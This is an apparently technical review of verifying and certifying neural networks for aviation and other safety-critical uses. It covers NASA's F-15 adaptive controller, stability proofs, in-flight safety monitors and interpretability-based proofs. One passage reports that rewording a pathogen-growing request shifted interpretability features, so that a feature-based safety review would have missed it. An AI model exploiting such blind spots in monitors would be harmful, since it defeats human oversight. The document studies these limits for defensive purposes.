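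But the rules don't describe the network exactly, because they define boxes and the true regions usually have slanted sides. Suppose two neurons have reference points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that the border between their regions runs diagonally. If the first neuron's training inputs are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), its box spans 0 to 0.9 in both directions. If the second neuron's are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), its box spans 0.1 to 1. The network assigns (0.8, 0.8) to the second neuron, but the point lies in both boxes. It assigns (0.95, 0) to the first neuron, though neither box contains that point.

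Darrah and colleagues measured the mismatch on a standard set of 150 iris flowers, which the network sorted into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They trained on four-fifths of the flowers, tested on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every flower. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers. The researchers had no comparable figure for the flight data and were still looking for a way to measure accuracy there.

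They called the algorithm simplistic and wanted to describe the regions more precisely. But they expected that an exact description might be no easier to understand than the weights, and saw a definite trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

### Whether rules can stand in for the network

D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) were more optimistic about this trade-off. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, they reported very high fidelity between their extracted rules and the network, on both traditional examples and real-world problems. But rules can have high fidelity without being equivalent to the network. If the two agree on 99% of inputs, a reviewer who approves the rules has learned nothing about what the network does on the other 1%, and may not know which inputs those are.

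If a short list of rules matched the network exactly, engineers could install the rules instead and certify them as ordinary software. They would need the network only if it ran faster or used less memory. If the match is only approximate, approving the rules does not approve the network. Rule extraction therefore helps certification most when the rules are exact, short and slower to run than the network. The robot arm example suggests that exact rules are rarely short.

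Approximate rules are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. If a rule extends beyond the permitted altitudes, engineers have good reason to examine the network. A sensible-looking rule is much weaker evidence that the network works correctly, especially if it comes from Darrah and colleagues' algorithm, which takes its limits from the training data and doesn't check what the network does between the training points. Darrah and colleagues suggested running the rules through a model checker, a program that searches all of a system's possible states for violations, but a proof about the rules applies to the network only to the extent that the rules match its behavior.

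### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is a newer attempt to work out the procedure that a network's weights implement, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of explanation to shorten proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses a calculation called attention to set how much each item in a sequence contributes to the answer. In these networks, attention rises steeply with the size of a number, and the network then copies whichever number gets the most attention.

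A computer can run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences and count the correct answers. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs of a minimum accuracy that take less computation. One proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on more varied sequences. A shorter kind of proof also uses the explanation of attention, replacing part of the calculation with a simple approximation and assuming the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out.

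| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best result from the shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less work than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, which is useless.

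Among short proofs of the same kind, those whose approximation matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore use the bounds to test an explanation. A wrong explanation leaves much of the network's behaviour unexplained, and the bound has to allow for the worst case in that behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a measure of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

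The main obstacle was that small errors added up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, each error was small, but they had no explanation of how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error.

These proofs also concern average accuracy over all sequences, whereas Zakrzewski's bounds hold for each input. A fuel gauge guaranteed to be right 95.3% of the time would not meet aviation requirements. Finding the largest of four numbers is also a task with an exact reference, so understanding the network reduced the computation needed for the proof but did not replace the specification.

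### Proofs about parts of larger networks

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of features. Ideally, people can recognise what each feature stands for. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

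ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + t_l

Here ε_l is the largest possible error at layer l, K_l is that layer's Lipschitz constant, and t_l is the new error the layer adds. If every K_l is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. The same growth makes Zakrzewski's constants loose for networks with many layers.

The researchers tested the idea on small language models, including one with 33 million weights that generates children's stories. They obtained a meaningful bound for one layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error came from features that act together on the same neuron. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total at a typical neuron. Changing the training raised this to 80% but also made the error in the description 20% larger.

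Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an automated verifier instead of a hand-written proof. They looked for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is held at constant values. Researchers usually check a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues connected a copy of the circuit to the same inputs as the full network and used the verifier to prove that the two outputs stayed close for every input in a small region around each sample.

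On four image-recognition tasks, circuits researchers would have accepted after ordinary sampling stayed faithful throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits stayed faithful in every case and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the sampled ones. But finding a verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second.

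A verified circuit also may not be the only explanation. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, one component alone reproduces the network's output, and so do two other components together. Both circuits match the network for every input, so an investigator can't use the proof to decide which one is the reason for the output.

For language models, researchers commonly read features from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. This raises the same problem as extracted rules, because people inspect the imitation but use the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen first activated features for the biological sense of "culture". After a minor rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and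 a safety reviewer who relied on them would have let the request through.

In the least stable layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place. Rewording the whole sentence left about two. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between individual layers and their imitations over sets of similar inputs. The difference was substantial throughout GPT-2 and grew in the later layers. Retraining one imitation using the verifier's bounds reduced the proven limit on this difference by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive a rewording.

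The imitation explains only part of this. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym, so a perfectly faithful explanation would sometimes have to change too. Ladner and Althoff also had to construct the set of inputs for each layer separately, because verifiers could not yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers something narrower, the attention calculation in pretrained transformers. Its method certifies, for example, that the same few positions in a text receive the most attention for all inputs within a bounded distance of the original. This extends an observation about one sentence to nearby inputs, but it describes a mechanism and does not establish whether the model's answer is right.

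*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Kurd and Kelly wanted to locate hazards so that engineers could remove them. For large networks, removing hazards remains as uncertain as locating them.

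## Networks that keep learning during operation

Grid proofs, random samples and extracted rules all describe a network with one set of weights. An online-learning network changes its weights as it runs, so the network in flight soon differs from the one engineers checked on the ground.

A network with a single weight w can show the problem. It multiplies its input by w, which starts at 0.5, so an input of 2 gives 1.0. If the desired output is 2, a simple learning rule might raise w to 0.7, and the same input then gives 1.4. Another step raises w to 0.82 and the output to 1.64. If engineers had proved before the flight that an input of 2 never gives more than 1.2, their proof would have been correct for the original weight but would have stopped applying after the first step.

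Zakrzewski's comparison with a look-up table doesn't apply to networks that keep learning, because it needs a network that has finished training. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe the same obstacle in certification in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, because DO-178B requires software to behave in service as it did in testing.

They also cite a reply by Santhanam, who pointed out that adaptive software is deterministic too, since the same starting weights and the same sequence of inputs produce the same outputs. This suggests treating the weights as extra inputs to a larger, fixed function. But the networks that NASA flew on an F-15 in 2006 had 23 weights in total, and a grid with 20 intervals for each weight would have about 2.6 × 10³⁰ points, even before varying speed or altitude. The starting point is also uncertain, because a pilot may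 switch learning on in mid-flight or the computer may restart.

Limiting the weights gives a guarantee that is easier to obtain. If a weight must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and its input between −10 and 10, that weight can't change the output by more than 5, whatever the network learns. The sum of these maximum contributions limits the size of the network's correction. It doesn't guarantee that the correction helps, and tight limits on the weights may stop the network from learning enough.

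### NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System

Research on adaptive control began in the early 1950s with autopilots. It declined after the crash of an X-15 rocket plane, according to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* by Burken, Hanson and colleagues. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System later returned to the idea, using neural networks meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

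The first generation paired the pre-trained model of the undamaged aircraft with an online-learning network that mapped the changes caused by a failure. The online-learning network was the dynamic cell structure from which Darrah and colleagues extracted rules. The second generation learned corrections directly from the errors in the aircraft's response, without identifying what had changed. NASA planned to test the software on a ground bench and then fly it in a limited range of conditions with simulated failures.

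The second-generation controller worked in four steps:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into the response of a well-behaved aircraft.
2. The controller used a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate which control-surface positions should produce that response.
3. Conventional feedback corrected differences between the intended and actual response.
4. Three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, learned from the errors and added corrections of their own.

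Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. Eighty times a second, it changed each weight W by

ΔW = −G(EB + L|E|W)Δt

Here E is the error signal, B is the input that the weight multiplies, and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero. The engineers limited the size of the weights. They also gave the error signals a dead zone, a range of small errors that the networks ignored, so that the networks would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft.

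The system was meant to cope with jammed control surfaces, such as a stuck rudder, and with damage that changed the aerodynamics. To simulate a jam, NASA froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the F-15's pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft. To simulate damage, engineers changed how the canards, small surfaces in front of the wings, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable.

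### What simulation and flight tests found

In simulation, the type of network made a large difference. In *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues compared three online-learning networks, including the sigma-pi type that NASA later flew in a simplified form. With the right stabilator locked at −4 degrees, the standard deviation of the roll-rate error was 1.30 degrees per second without a network. The sigma-pi network raised it to 1.69, while the other two lowered it to 0.84 and 0.92. In pitch, all three networks improved on the controller alone.

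With the stabilator locked at +8 degrees, the simulated aircraft became unstable both without a network and with the sigma-pi network. The other two networks kept it stable.

Flight tests of the second generation began in early 2006. When the engineers used the canards to simulate damage, the networks generally improved pitch control significantly. Results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that two pilots flying in close formation both rated the aircraft 2 for fine tracking when nothing had failed, on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control.

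| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot | Rating without learning | Rating with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (trim) position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal (trim) position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and add to its next swing. With the stabilator 2 degrees away from trim, pilot A's aircraft was more responsive while pilot B's oscillated, even though the software and the failure were the same.

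To find out why, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights from the end of each flight test and held them constant in a model of the aircraft. Only the weights from pilot B's two oscillating flights gave an abnormal roll response. The networks had learned different weights in different flights, so the pilots ended up with different controllers. Testing the software with one pilot did not reveal how it would behave with the other, which is an example of the fixed-function problem.

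The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating without network learning improved from 5 to 3 between flights, and the pilots unconsciously began moving the stick diagonally to counter the unwanted roll. This made it harder to separate the networks' contribution from the pilots' and may have affected what the networks learned.

For the stabilator frozen at trim, Burken and colleagues give average ratings of 4 without learning and 5 with it. The ratings in the table produce these averages if pilot B's roll rating is used, but the first average rests on only three ratings and the second on two, so a single different rating could have reversed their order. The evidence that learning made the aircraft harder to fly is therefore weak, but the oscillations are well documented.

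### Why the networks caused oscillation

A weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction contributed most to pilot B's abnormal roll response. In the model, strengthening the roll weight from −0.15, where it had settled, to −0.5, the limit the engineers had set, restored normal behaviour.

The network's dead zone, a precaution against learning too much, prevented it from making this change. The engineers had set the zone at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. During the formation flight, the roll errors stayed inside the zone even while the aircraft oscillated, so the network ignored them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommended a smaller dead zone but warned against making the system too sensitive.

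Burken and colleagues also found a fault in the choice of inputs. One input, the output of the conventional feedback, depended on the same errors that drove the learning. The input and the learning signal therefore usually had the same sign, and its weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays between the network and the flight computer created further errors, which made the weight grow until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation caused more errors, which made the weight grow faster.

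NASA removed this input in an improved version, Gen2a. It also gave each axis one dead zone instead of several, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, and made old weights decay. In a test of banking from side to side with the stabilator frozen, the largest roll-rate error was 7 degrees per second with learning and about 14 without it. Pilots gave Gen2a an average rating of 3 for formation flying. These results show that a better design can make learning useful, but they cover only the failures and flight conditions NASA tested.

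### Stability proofs and Lyapunov functions

The second-generation design already had a stability proof when it oscillated. The proof used a Lyapunov function, which is somewhat like a measure of energy. The function is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If it always decreases as the system moves, the system must approach the desired state, and engineers can show this without calculating the system's exact path.

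Let e be the difference between the intended and actual roll rate, and suppose that the controller reduces it according to

de/dt = −2e

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = e². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2e × de/dt = −4e²

This is negative unless e is already zero, so the error shrinks towards zero from any starting value. If a disturbance d also acts on the aircraft, the equation becomes de/dt = −2e + d. When d is never larger than 1 in either direction,

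dV/dt = −4e² + 2ed ≤ −2|e|(2|e| − 1)

V now falls only while the error is larger than 0.5. The error may never reach zero, but it shrinks to about 0.5 or less. For a learning network, engineers usually add terms to V that measure how far the weights are from suitable values, because the weights change along with the error.

The guarantee depends on the equation and on the limit for d. If a failure raises d to 10, the error may settle at 5. If a failure reverses the effect of a control, so that de/dt = 2e, V grows and the error has no bound. Engineers therefore have to show that the failures they expect are covered by the proof, which does not apply to failures outside its assumptions.

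On the F-15, the proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. A roll-rate error that swings forever between −14 and 14 degrees per second meets that condition, but no pilot would accept it. Jacklin and colleagues add that the theory does not let engineers calculate how large the final error could be or how long the system would take to reach it. That time matters because a learning controller may have only a few seconds to settle.

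Delays can also invalidate a proof that leaves them out. For de/dt = −ke, where e is the error and k is how strongly the controller reacts to it, the function V = e² proves stability for any positive k. But if the controller responds to the error from τ seconds ago, the system is stable only while kτ is below π/2. The delay on the F-15 was between 0.05 and 0.0625 seconds. In this equation, k would have to stay below about 31 for the shorter delay and 25 for the longer one. A real aircraft is far more complicated, but the example shows how a network that keeps strengthening the controller's reaction can make a stable system unstable.

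### Checking stability region by region

Finding a Lyapunov function for a whole aircraft is difficult. Wen, Callahan and Napolitano (1997), in *Verifying Stability of Dynamic Soft-computing Systems*, proposed dividing the problem into regions where the controller is almost linear. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network and use its inputs and outputs to train a second model, which consists of a few linear rules.
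2. Combine this model with the equations of the machine that the network controls, and calculate how the whole system moves from each state.
3. Train another rule-based model on those movements. Each rule dominates in one region.
4. Use standard methods, including Lyapunov functions, to check stability inside each region and at the borders between regions.

The borders matter because a system can be stable under each of two rules and still become unstable as it switches between them.

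Wen and colleagues tried this on a network that balanced a pole on a moving cart. They reduced the controller to four linear rules, each giving the force on the cart as a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular speed, plus a constant. They then plotted the system's path from several starting points and concluded that the upright position was stable. Such a plot supports the conclusion but does not prove it for every starting point.

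Any guarantee from the method applies to the rule-based model and, as with extracted rules, extends to the network only if engineers also bound the difference between the two. Wen and colleagues chose the number of regions by trial and error, and showed that a poor choice could produce rules that hardly resembled the original function. They also warned that failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable.

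The method was intended for a neural autopilot for a one-tenth scale model of a Boeing 747, but only after the network's weights were fixed. It can therefore check a learning network only at one moment. Engineers have to repeat the analysis if the network keeps learning or if damage changes the aircraft's equations. The method offers no guarantee while the network is adapting to a failure.

### The confidence tool

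Since engineers can't check every future set of weights, NASA also developed ways to monitor the network in flight. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a confidence tool that puts an error bar around each output. If the tool's assumptions hold, the bar has a 95% probability of containing the correct value.

The tool uses Bayesian statistics to calculate which values of the network's weights are plausible, given the data the network has learned from. The error bar is wider when the network's output varies more across those values.

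The calculation is simple for a network that multiplies one input x by one weight w. Suppose that before training the weight has an uncertainty of s, expressed as a standard deviation, and that measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ. After training, the variance of the weight is

1 / (1/s² + Σx²/σ²)

where the sum runs over the training inputs. With s = 1, σ = 0.5 and four training inputs of 1, the variance is 1/17, and the standard deviation is about 0.24. For a new input of 1, the 95% error bar is 1.96 times this, or ±0.48. For an input of 3, it is ±1.43, because any error in the weight has three times the effect. More training data would make the bar narrower. If a failure made the errors larger and the calculation raised σ to 2, the bar for an input of 1 would widen to ±1.39.

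In simulations of the F-15, the error bar widened much more when a control surface jammed than in normal flight. In one run, the jam left the aircraft close to its stability limit. The network's output oscillated widely, and its error bar was very wide. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure and found that the bar widened sharply at first. It was much narrower during later pilot commands, as the network learned to compensate.

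The 95% figure assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A jammed surface may push the errors in one direction, so the figure could be wrong just when the pilot most needs it. Even if the assumption holds, 5% of outputs lie outside their error bars, an average of four every second at 80 outputs a second. The tool can therefore indicate that the network is performing poorly, but it can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

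A narrow bar can also be misleading. Learning may settle on weights that are better than all similar ones but worse than a very different set. Jacklin and colleagues point out that the tool's output doesn't show whether this has happened.

Once the controller has the aircraft flying smoothly, the control signals hardly change, and the learning algorithm may start fitting sensor noise. Engineers can stop the learning at that point or add small test movements to produce useful data, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very hard to verify.

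### What to do when the error bar widens

Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the confidence tool's output to stop and restart learning. Stopping keeps the weights from getting worse, but it may preserve a half-learned correction. The flight computer could instead limit the network's output or return control to the conventional software.

In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) designed a safety monitor for the F-15 that combined the last two responses. The monitor did not calculate error bars. Its simplified version checked six signals: the tracking error and the network's output for each of roll, pitch and yaw.

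The monitor placed a band around each signal and moved the band as the signal changed, but only up to a maximum speed. If a signal jumped to the edge of its band, the monitor held it there immediately. If the signal stayed beyond the edge for a set time, the aircraft returned to its conventional control software. A fixed outer range caught signals that drifted too slowly to reach the edge of the moving band. In one simulated failure, the monitor raised an alarm 0.125 seconds after a signal crossed its limit.

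Napolitano and colleagues first considered monitoring 36 signals, including measures of the network's weights. None was redundant. One simulated failure showed up in the output but not in the sum of the weights, and another showed up in the sum but not in the output. They reduced the number of signals to make the monitor easier to validate, though this risked slower detection or more false alarms.

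If the monitor works correctly, the network's correction can't exceed a set size or keep changing too quickly, but the aircraft could still become uncontrollable. In a flight test, the pilot could switch off the simulated failure and return to a healthy aircraft with proven software. Real damage would remain after the switch to that software. In the simulation with the stabilator locked at +8 degrees, the aircraft was unstable without a network, so returning to conventional control would not have stabilized it.

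Detecting real damage is also harder than handling a planned test. A sudden failure disturbs the same signals that the monitor checks. An earlier version of the monitor therefore relaxed its limits briefly after each simulated failure, so that the test would not end at once. This was possible because the start time of the failure was known. In an accident, the monitor would first have to detect the damage, and it might switch the network off just as the network began to help.

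### Model checking of the learning process

Monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun. In 2005, researchers at the University of Kent used Uppaal, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, to try to prove in advance that a network would learn its task on time.

Their network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It had to learn the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers described each neuron as a small machine that waits for its inputs, calculates for five units of time, sends its output and updates its weights. They set the learning rate at 0.05, started the weights near 0.2 and allowed 5,000 units of time for learning.

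The researchers counted the network as successful when its output was on the correct side of 0.5. Because a network may find the right answers and lose them again as training continues, they wanted to prove that it would succeed before the deadline and stay successful. Uppaal could not check that statement directly, so they added a test component that would enter a "fail" state if the network gave a wrong answer after the deadline. The model checker found that this state was unreachable and that the network would never get stuck with no possible next step.

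This is stronger evidence than a set of successful simulations, which can't show that a failure never happens. But the guarantee covers only one tiny network under the modelled conditions, with time in arbitrary units. Its task, exclusive-or, has only four possible inputs, and the correct answers never change. When an aircraft is damaged, its network has to learn a new task from noisy measurements. Engineers may not have anticipated that task, and a proof that the network can learn to cope with one failure doesn't show that it can learn to cope with another.

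The continuous motion of an aircraft creates a further difficulty, because model checkers work best on systems with a limited number of distinct states. Jacklin and colleagues describe rounding continuous quantities to a few values, but if the rounding is too coarse, the model checker may miss dangerous states. They found model checking more useful for the supervisory software that decides when to switch a controller on or off. Engineers could use it to prove, for example, that the software always disconnects a network after an alarm, even if they can't prove what the network will learn.

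### Certification of learning in service

Jacklin and colleagues noted that DO-178B gave no explicit guidance on adaptive systems. They expected certification to require analysis, simulation and monitoring, but warned that nobody knew how much confidence these methods would justify together.

Engineers who can list the likely failures in advance may not need learning in flight. With gain scheduling, they calculate controller settings on the ground for different flight conditions or aircraft configurations, and the computer selects among them. Each setting is fixed, so engineers can check it before use. Jacklin and colleagues recommend learning systems mainly where nobody can predict how the aircraft will behave. In those cases, engineers also find it hardest to say what a proof or test should cover.

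The cautious reports from Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) and the *AFE 87* project (2020) are too old to show where certification stands in 2025 and 2026. It is unconfirmed whether any aviation authority now accepts a network that learns in flight. Confirming this would require a recent approval of such a system, or current guidance covering networks whose weights change in service.

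## Certifying the development process

Proofs, random samples and extracted rules are all ways to check an existing network. In the 1990s, engineers developed a second strategy, checking how the network was made. They kept the usual software life cycle, from requirements through design, code and integration to final tests, and added steps for the training data, the network's structure and the training. Each step produces a document or test result that a reviewer can inspect.

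The premise of process certification is that a disciplined process makes serious faults unlikely. Aviation already relies on this premise for ordinary software. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) points out that safety engineers assume a rigorous enough process keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard, rather than estimating how often software will fail. They demand more rigour where the hazard is more severe.

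The objection to certifying the process is that a sound process can still produce a network with a dangerous fault. In hand-written code, a fault usually starts with a mistake, such as a misread requirement, that a reviewer may notice. A network can go wrong without any such mistake. Suppose developers follow and document every step, then test the trained network on 200 randomly chosen examples held back from training. If the network fails in 1% of its input domain, there is a 13% chance that none of the tests falls in that region. If it fails in 0.1%, the chance is 82%.

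How much the process is worth therefore depends on which faults its steps can catch.

### Requirements for data, structure and training

Mackall and colleagues' 2002 guide for NASA covers the whole life cycle, following IEEE/EIA 12207, a general software standard. Before turning to requirements, they ask whether the suppliers are capable and whether the team includes both neural network experts and engineers who have tested safety-critical systems.

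In addition to inputs and outputs, the requirements then specify the learning algorithm, the network's structure, the training data, the acceptable error and when training stops.

Reviewers of the data check that developers have listed every quantity that affects the result. A network for landing needs the positions of the flaps and landing gear as well as speed, altitude and angle of attack. The F-15 network's training data did not include landing. The data also covered canard angles only up to 5 degrees, the limit of the aircraft's control schedule, although the canards could move to 15.

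This kind of review should also catch a gap in the F-15 specification. Some of the sub-networks had large errors or grew too big, so engineers removed the troublesome flight conditions from those sub-networks' ranges. According to the specification, no data exist on which sub-networks this affected, so a later engineer could not tell from the document where each one was safe to use.

Mackall and colleagues decide how many examples are enough by dividing the number of weights by the allowed error. A network with 24 weights would need 2,400 examples for an allowed error of 1%, or 480 for 5%. The smallest F-15 training sets had about 500 examples, which by this rule is enough for a network with three inputs and about six hidden neurons at a 5% error. The rule only counts examples, so 2,400 examples at a single speed could satisfy it. Developers therefore also have to show that the data cover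 the whole domain.

The network's structure is harder to justify. A network with too few weights can't learn the task, and one with too many is prone to overtraining. Developers usually start with a small network and add neurons, or start with a large one and remove them, while monitoring the error. A reviewer can't trace the final size to a requirement, but can inspect the record of what the developers tried.

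Stopping criteria need the most care because training can end for the wrong reason. Developers may stop when the error falls below a threshold, after a fixed number of rounds, or when the weights barely change. Johann Schumann, who wrote the guide's mathematical appendix, shows three search algorithms starting from the same point on a smooth function of two variables. One reaches the minimum, one stalls far from it, and one diverges. A rule that stops training when progress stalls would end the stalled run as if it had reached the minimum. He therefore advises checking afterwards whether the algorithm reached a minimum. Even a minimum it did reach may be only local, meaning lower than its surroundings but higher than the best solution.

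### Output ranges and sensitivity

The network's errors on separate test data should be about as large as they were in training. Engineers also check whether each output is within its permitted range.

If an output falls outside the permitted range, the software can "clip" it to the nearest permitted value. This keeps extreme values from reaching the flight controls, but it can hide a fault. For example, if the correct output is 0.4, the upper limit is 0.6 and the network gives 0.9, the software clips the output to 0.6, which is in range but still 50% too high. Mackall and colleagues tell engineers to test the clipped points and the points around them.

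A sensitivity check measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a network gives these values for an aerodynamic coefficient:

| Mach number | Output | Change since the previous point | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The sensitivity is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. Between Mach 0.9 and 1.0 it is 21 times as high as on either side, so a sensor error of 0.01 there shifts the output by 0.021 instead of 0.001. Engineers would run more tests in that interval. The jump might be a training fault, or it might be correct, since the forces on an aircraft change quickly near the speed of sound. Engineers would need aerodynamic data to tell which, because the sensitivity check only locates the jump.

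Schumann tried this on a network with eight hidden neurons, trained on 656 points of a function with two smooth areas and a sharp transition between them. The sensitivity was low in the smooth areas and high at the transition, where he strongly advised closer analysis.

He also suggests that engineers need fewer tests where the sensitivity is low, because a correct output at one point then guarantees correct behaviour around it. The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how quickly the sensitivity can change. Schumann assumes the network has no abrupt changes. Zakrzewski's method calculates such a limit from the weights, so an engineer who combined the two methods could replace the assumption with a proof.

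### Scaling and conditioning

Numbers of very different sizes can make training look successful when it has failed. Schumann describes a network whose training met its stopping criterion after only 100 rounds, when the sum of the squared errors fell below the default threshold of 0.001. But the desired outputs were so small that the network could meet the threshold without having learned the task.

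The training data printed in the guide show how easily this happens. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the eight values of one coefficient lie between −0.0071 and 0.0009. A network that always gave 0 would have a total squared error of about 0.00013, well below the threshold, but its largest error would be 88% of the values' range. A limit on the largest error relative to the range, like the 15% in the F-15 specification, would reject such a network. Developers can also rescale the outputs before training.

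Conditioning concerns how evenly the error responds to changes in different weights. Consider a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two training examples whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 100). If the weights differ from their best values by u and v, half the sum of the squared errors is

E = ½u² + 5,000v²

The error curves upwards 10,000 times more steeply for v than for u. This ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature is the condition number, which is 1 for a perfectly conditioned problem.

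Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves each weight downhill in proportion to the slope. With a learning rate r, each step multiplies u by 1 − r and v by 1 − 10,000r.

- If r is 0.0003, each step multiplies v by −2, so the error in the second weight doubles every time and training diverges.
- If r is 0.0001, a single step corrects v, but u shrinks by only one part in 10,000. Halving it takes about 6,900 steps.
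- If developers first divide the second input by 100, the condition number falls to 1. With r = 1, a single step corrects both weights.

The F-15's inputs differed much more in scale. Mach numbers went up to 1.6 and altitudes up to 50,000 feet, a ratio of about 31,000, or nearly a billion when squared. More sophisticated methods are less affected by such differences. The F-15 developers used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which starts out much like gradient descent and later also uses the curvature of the error.

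Scaling the inputs does not always fix bad conditioning. Schumann considers a network with one tanh neuron that must learn the simple function y = x. Since tanh is nearly straight only around zero, the network must shrink a large input and then enlarge the result. For inputs up to 100, it might use 1,000 × tanh(0.001x), which gives 99.67 for an input of 100. One weight is a million times larger than the other, so the problem is badly conditioned.

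A bad condition number is a sign that training may have stalled or diverged, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the finished network. Training can still end with good weights despite bad conditioning, and a well-conditioned run will quickly produce a bad network if the training data are wrong.

### Code, integration and validation

Mackall and colleagues treat the code much like any other software. NASA had divided its network code into modules, so testers could examine the paths through each one. This tests the program but not the weights, as in the earlier example where a single test achieved full coverage.

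Reviewers also have to check the library functions the code calls. Schumann found an inaccurate exponential function on a small Lego robot controller. Such libraries may approximate the exponential by summing a series, which works best near zero. Ten terms give e¹ correctly to six decimal places but less than half the true value of e¹⁰. A network that calculates tanh from exponentials would inherit the error, even if its weights were perfect.

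At integration, engineers check that the network and the surrounding software use the same units, formats and ranges. In the first version of NASA's flight control system, another program estimated the aircraft's behaviour from sensor readings, and the software compared those estimates with the network's outputs. If the two used different forms, the software would compare the sensors with the wrong aircraft model. A range can also seem sensible but be wrong. Schumann notes that a rule forbidding altitudes below zero could be dangerous for an aircraft flying through Death Valley, parts of which are below sea level.

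Engineers validate the system in four test environments in turn: a simulation on an ordinary workstation, a simulator with some flight hardware, a simulator with the real flight control computers, and the aircraft. They do as much of the testing as possible in the cheapest one.

In the F-15 specification, engineers also disturb the network's eight inputs at two flight conditions and check that the aircraft still handles acceptably. They vary the Mach number, for example, by up to 0.04 in steps of 0.005. Changing one input at a time takes more than a hundred tests at each flight condition, while trying every combination would take more than a billion. The specification does not state which of these it requires.

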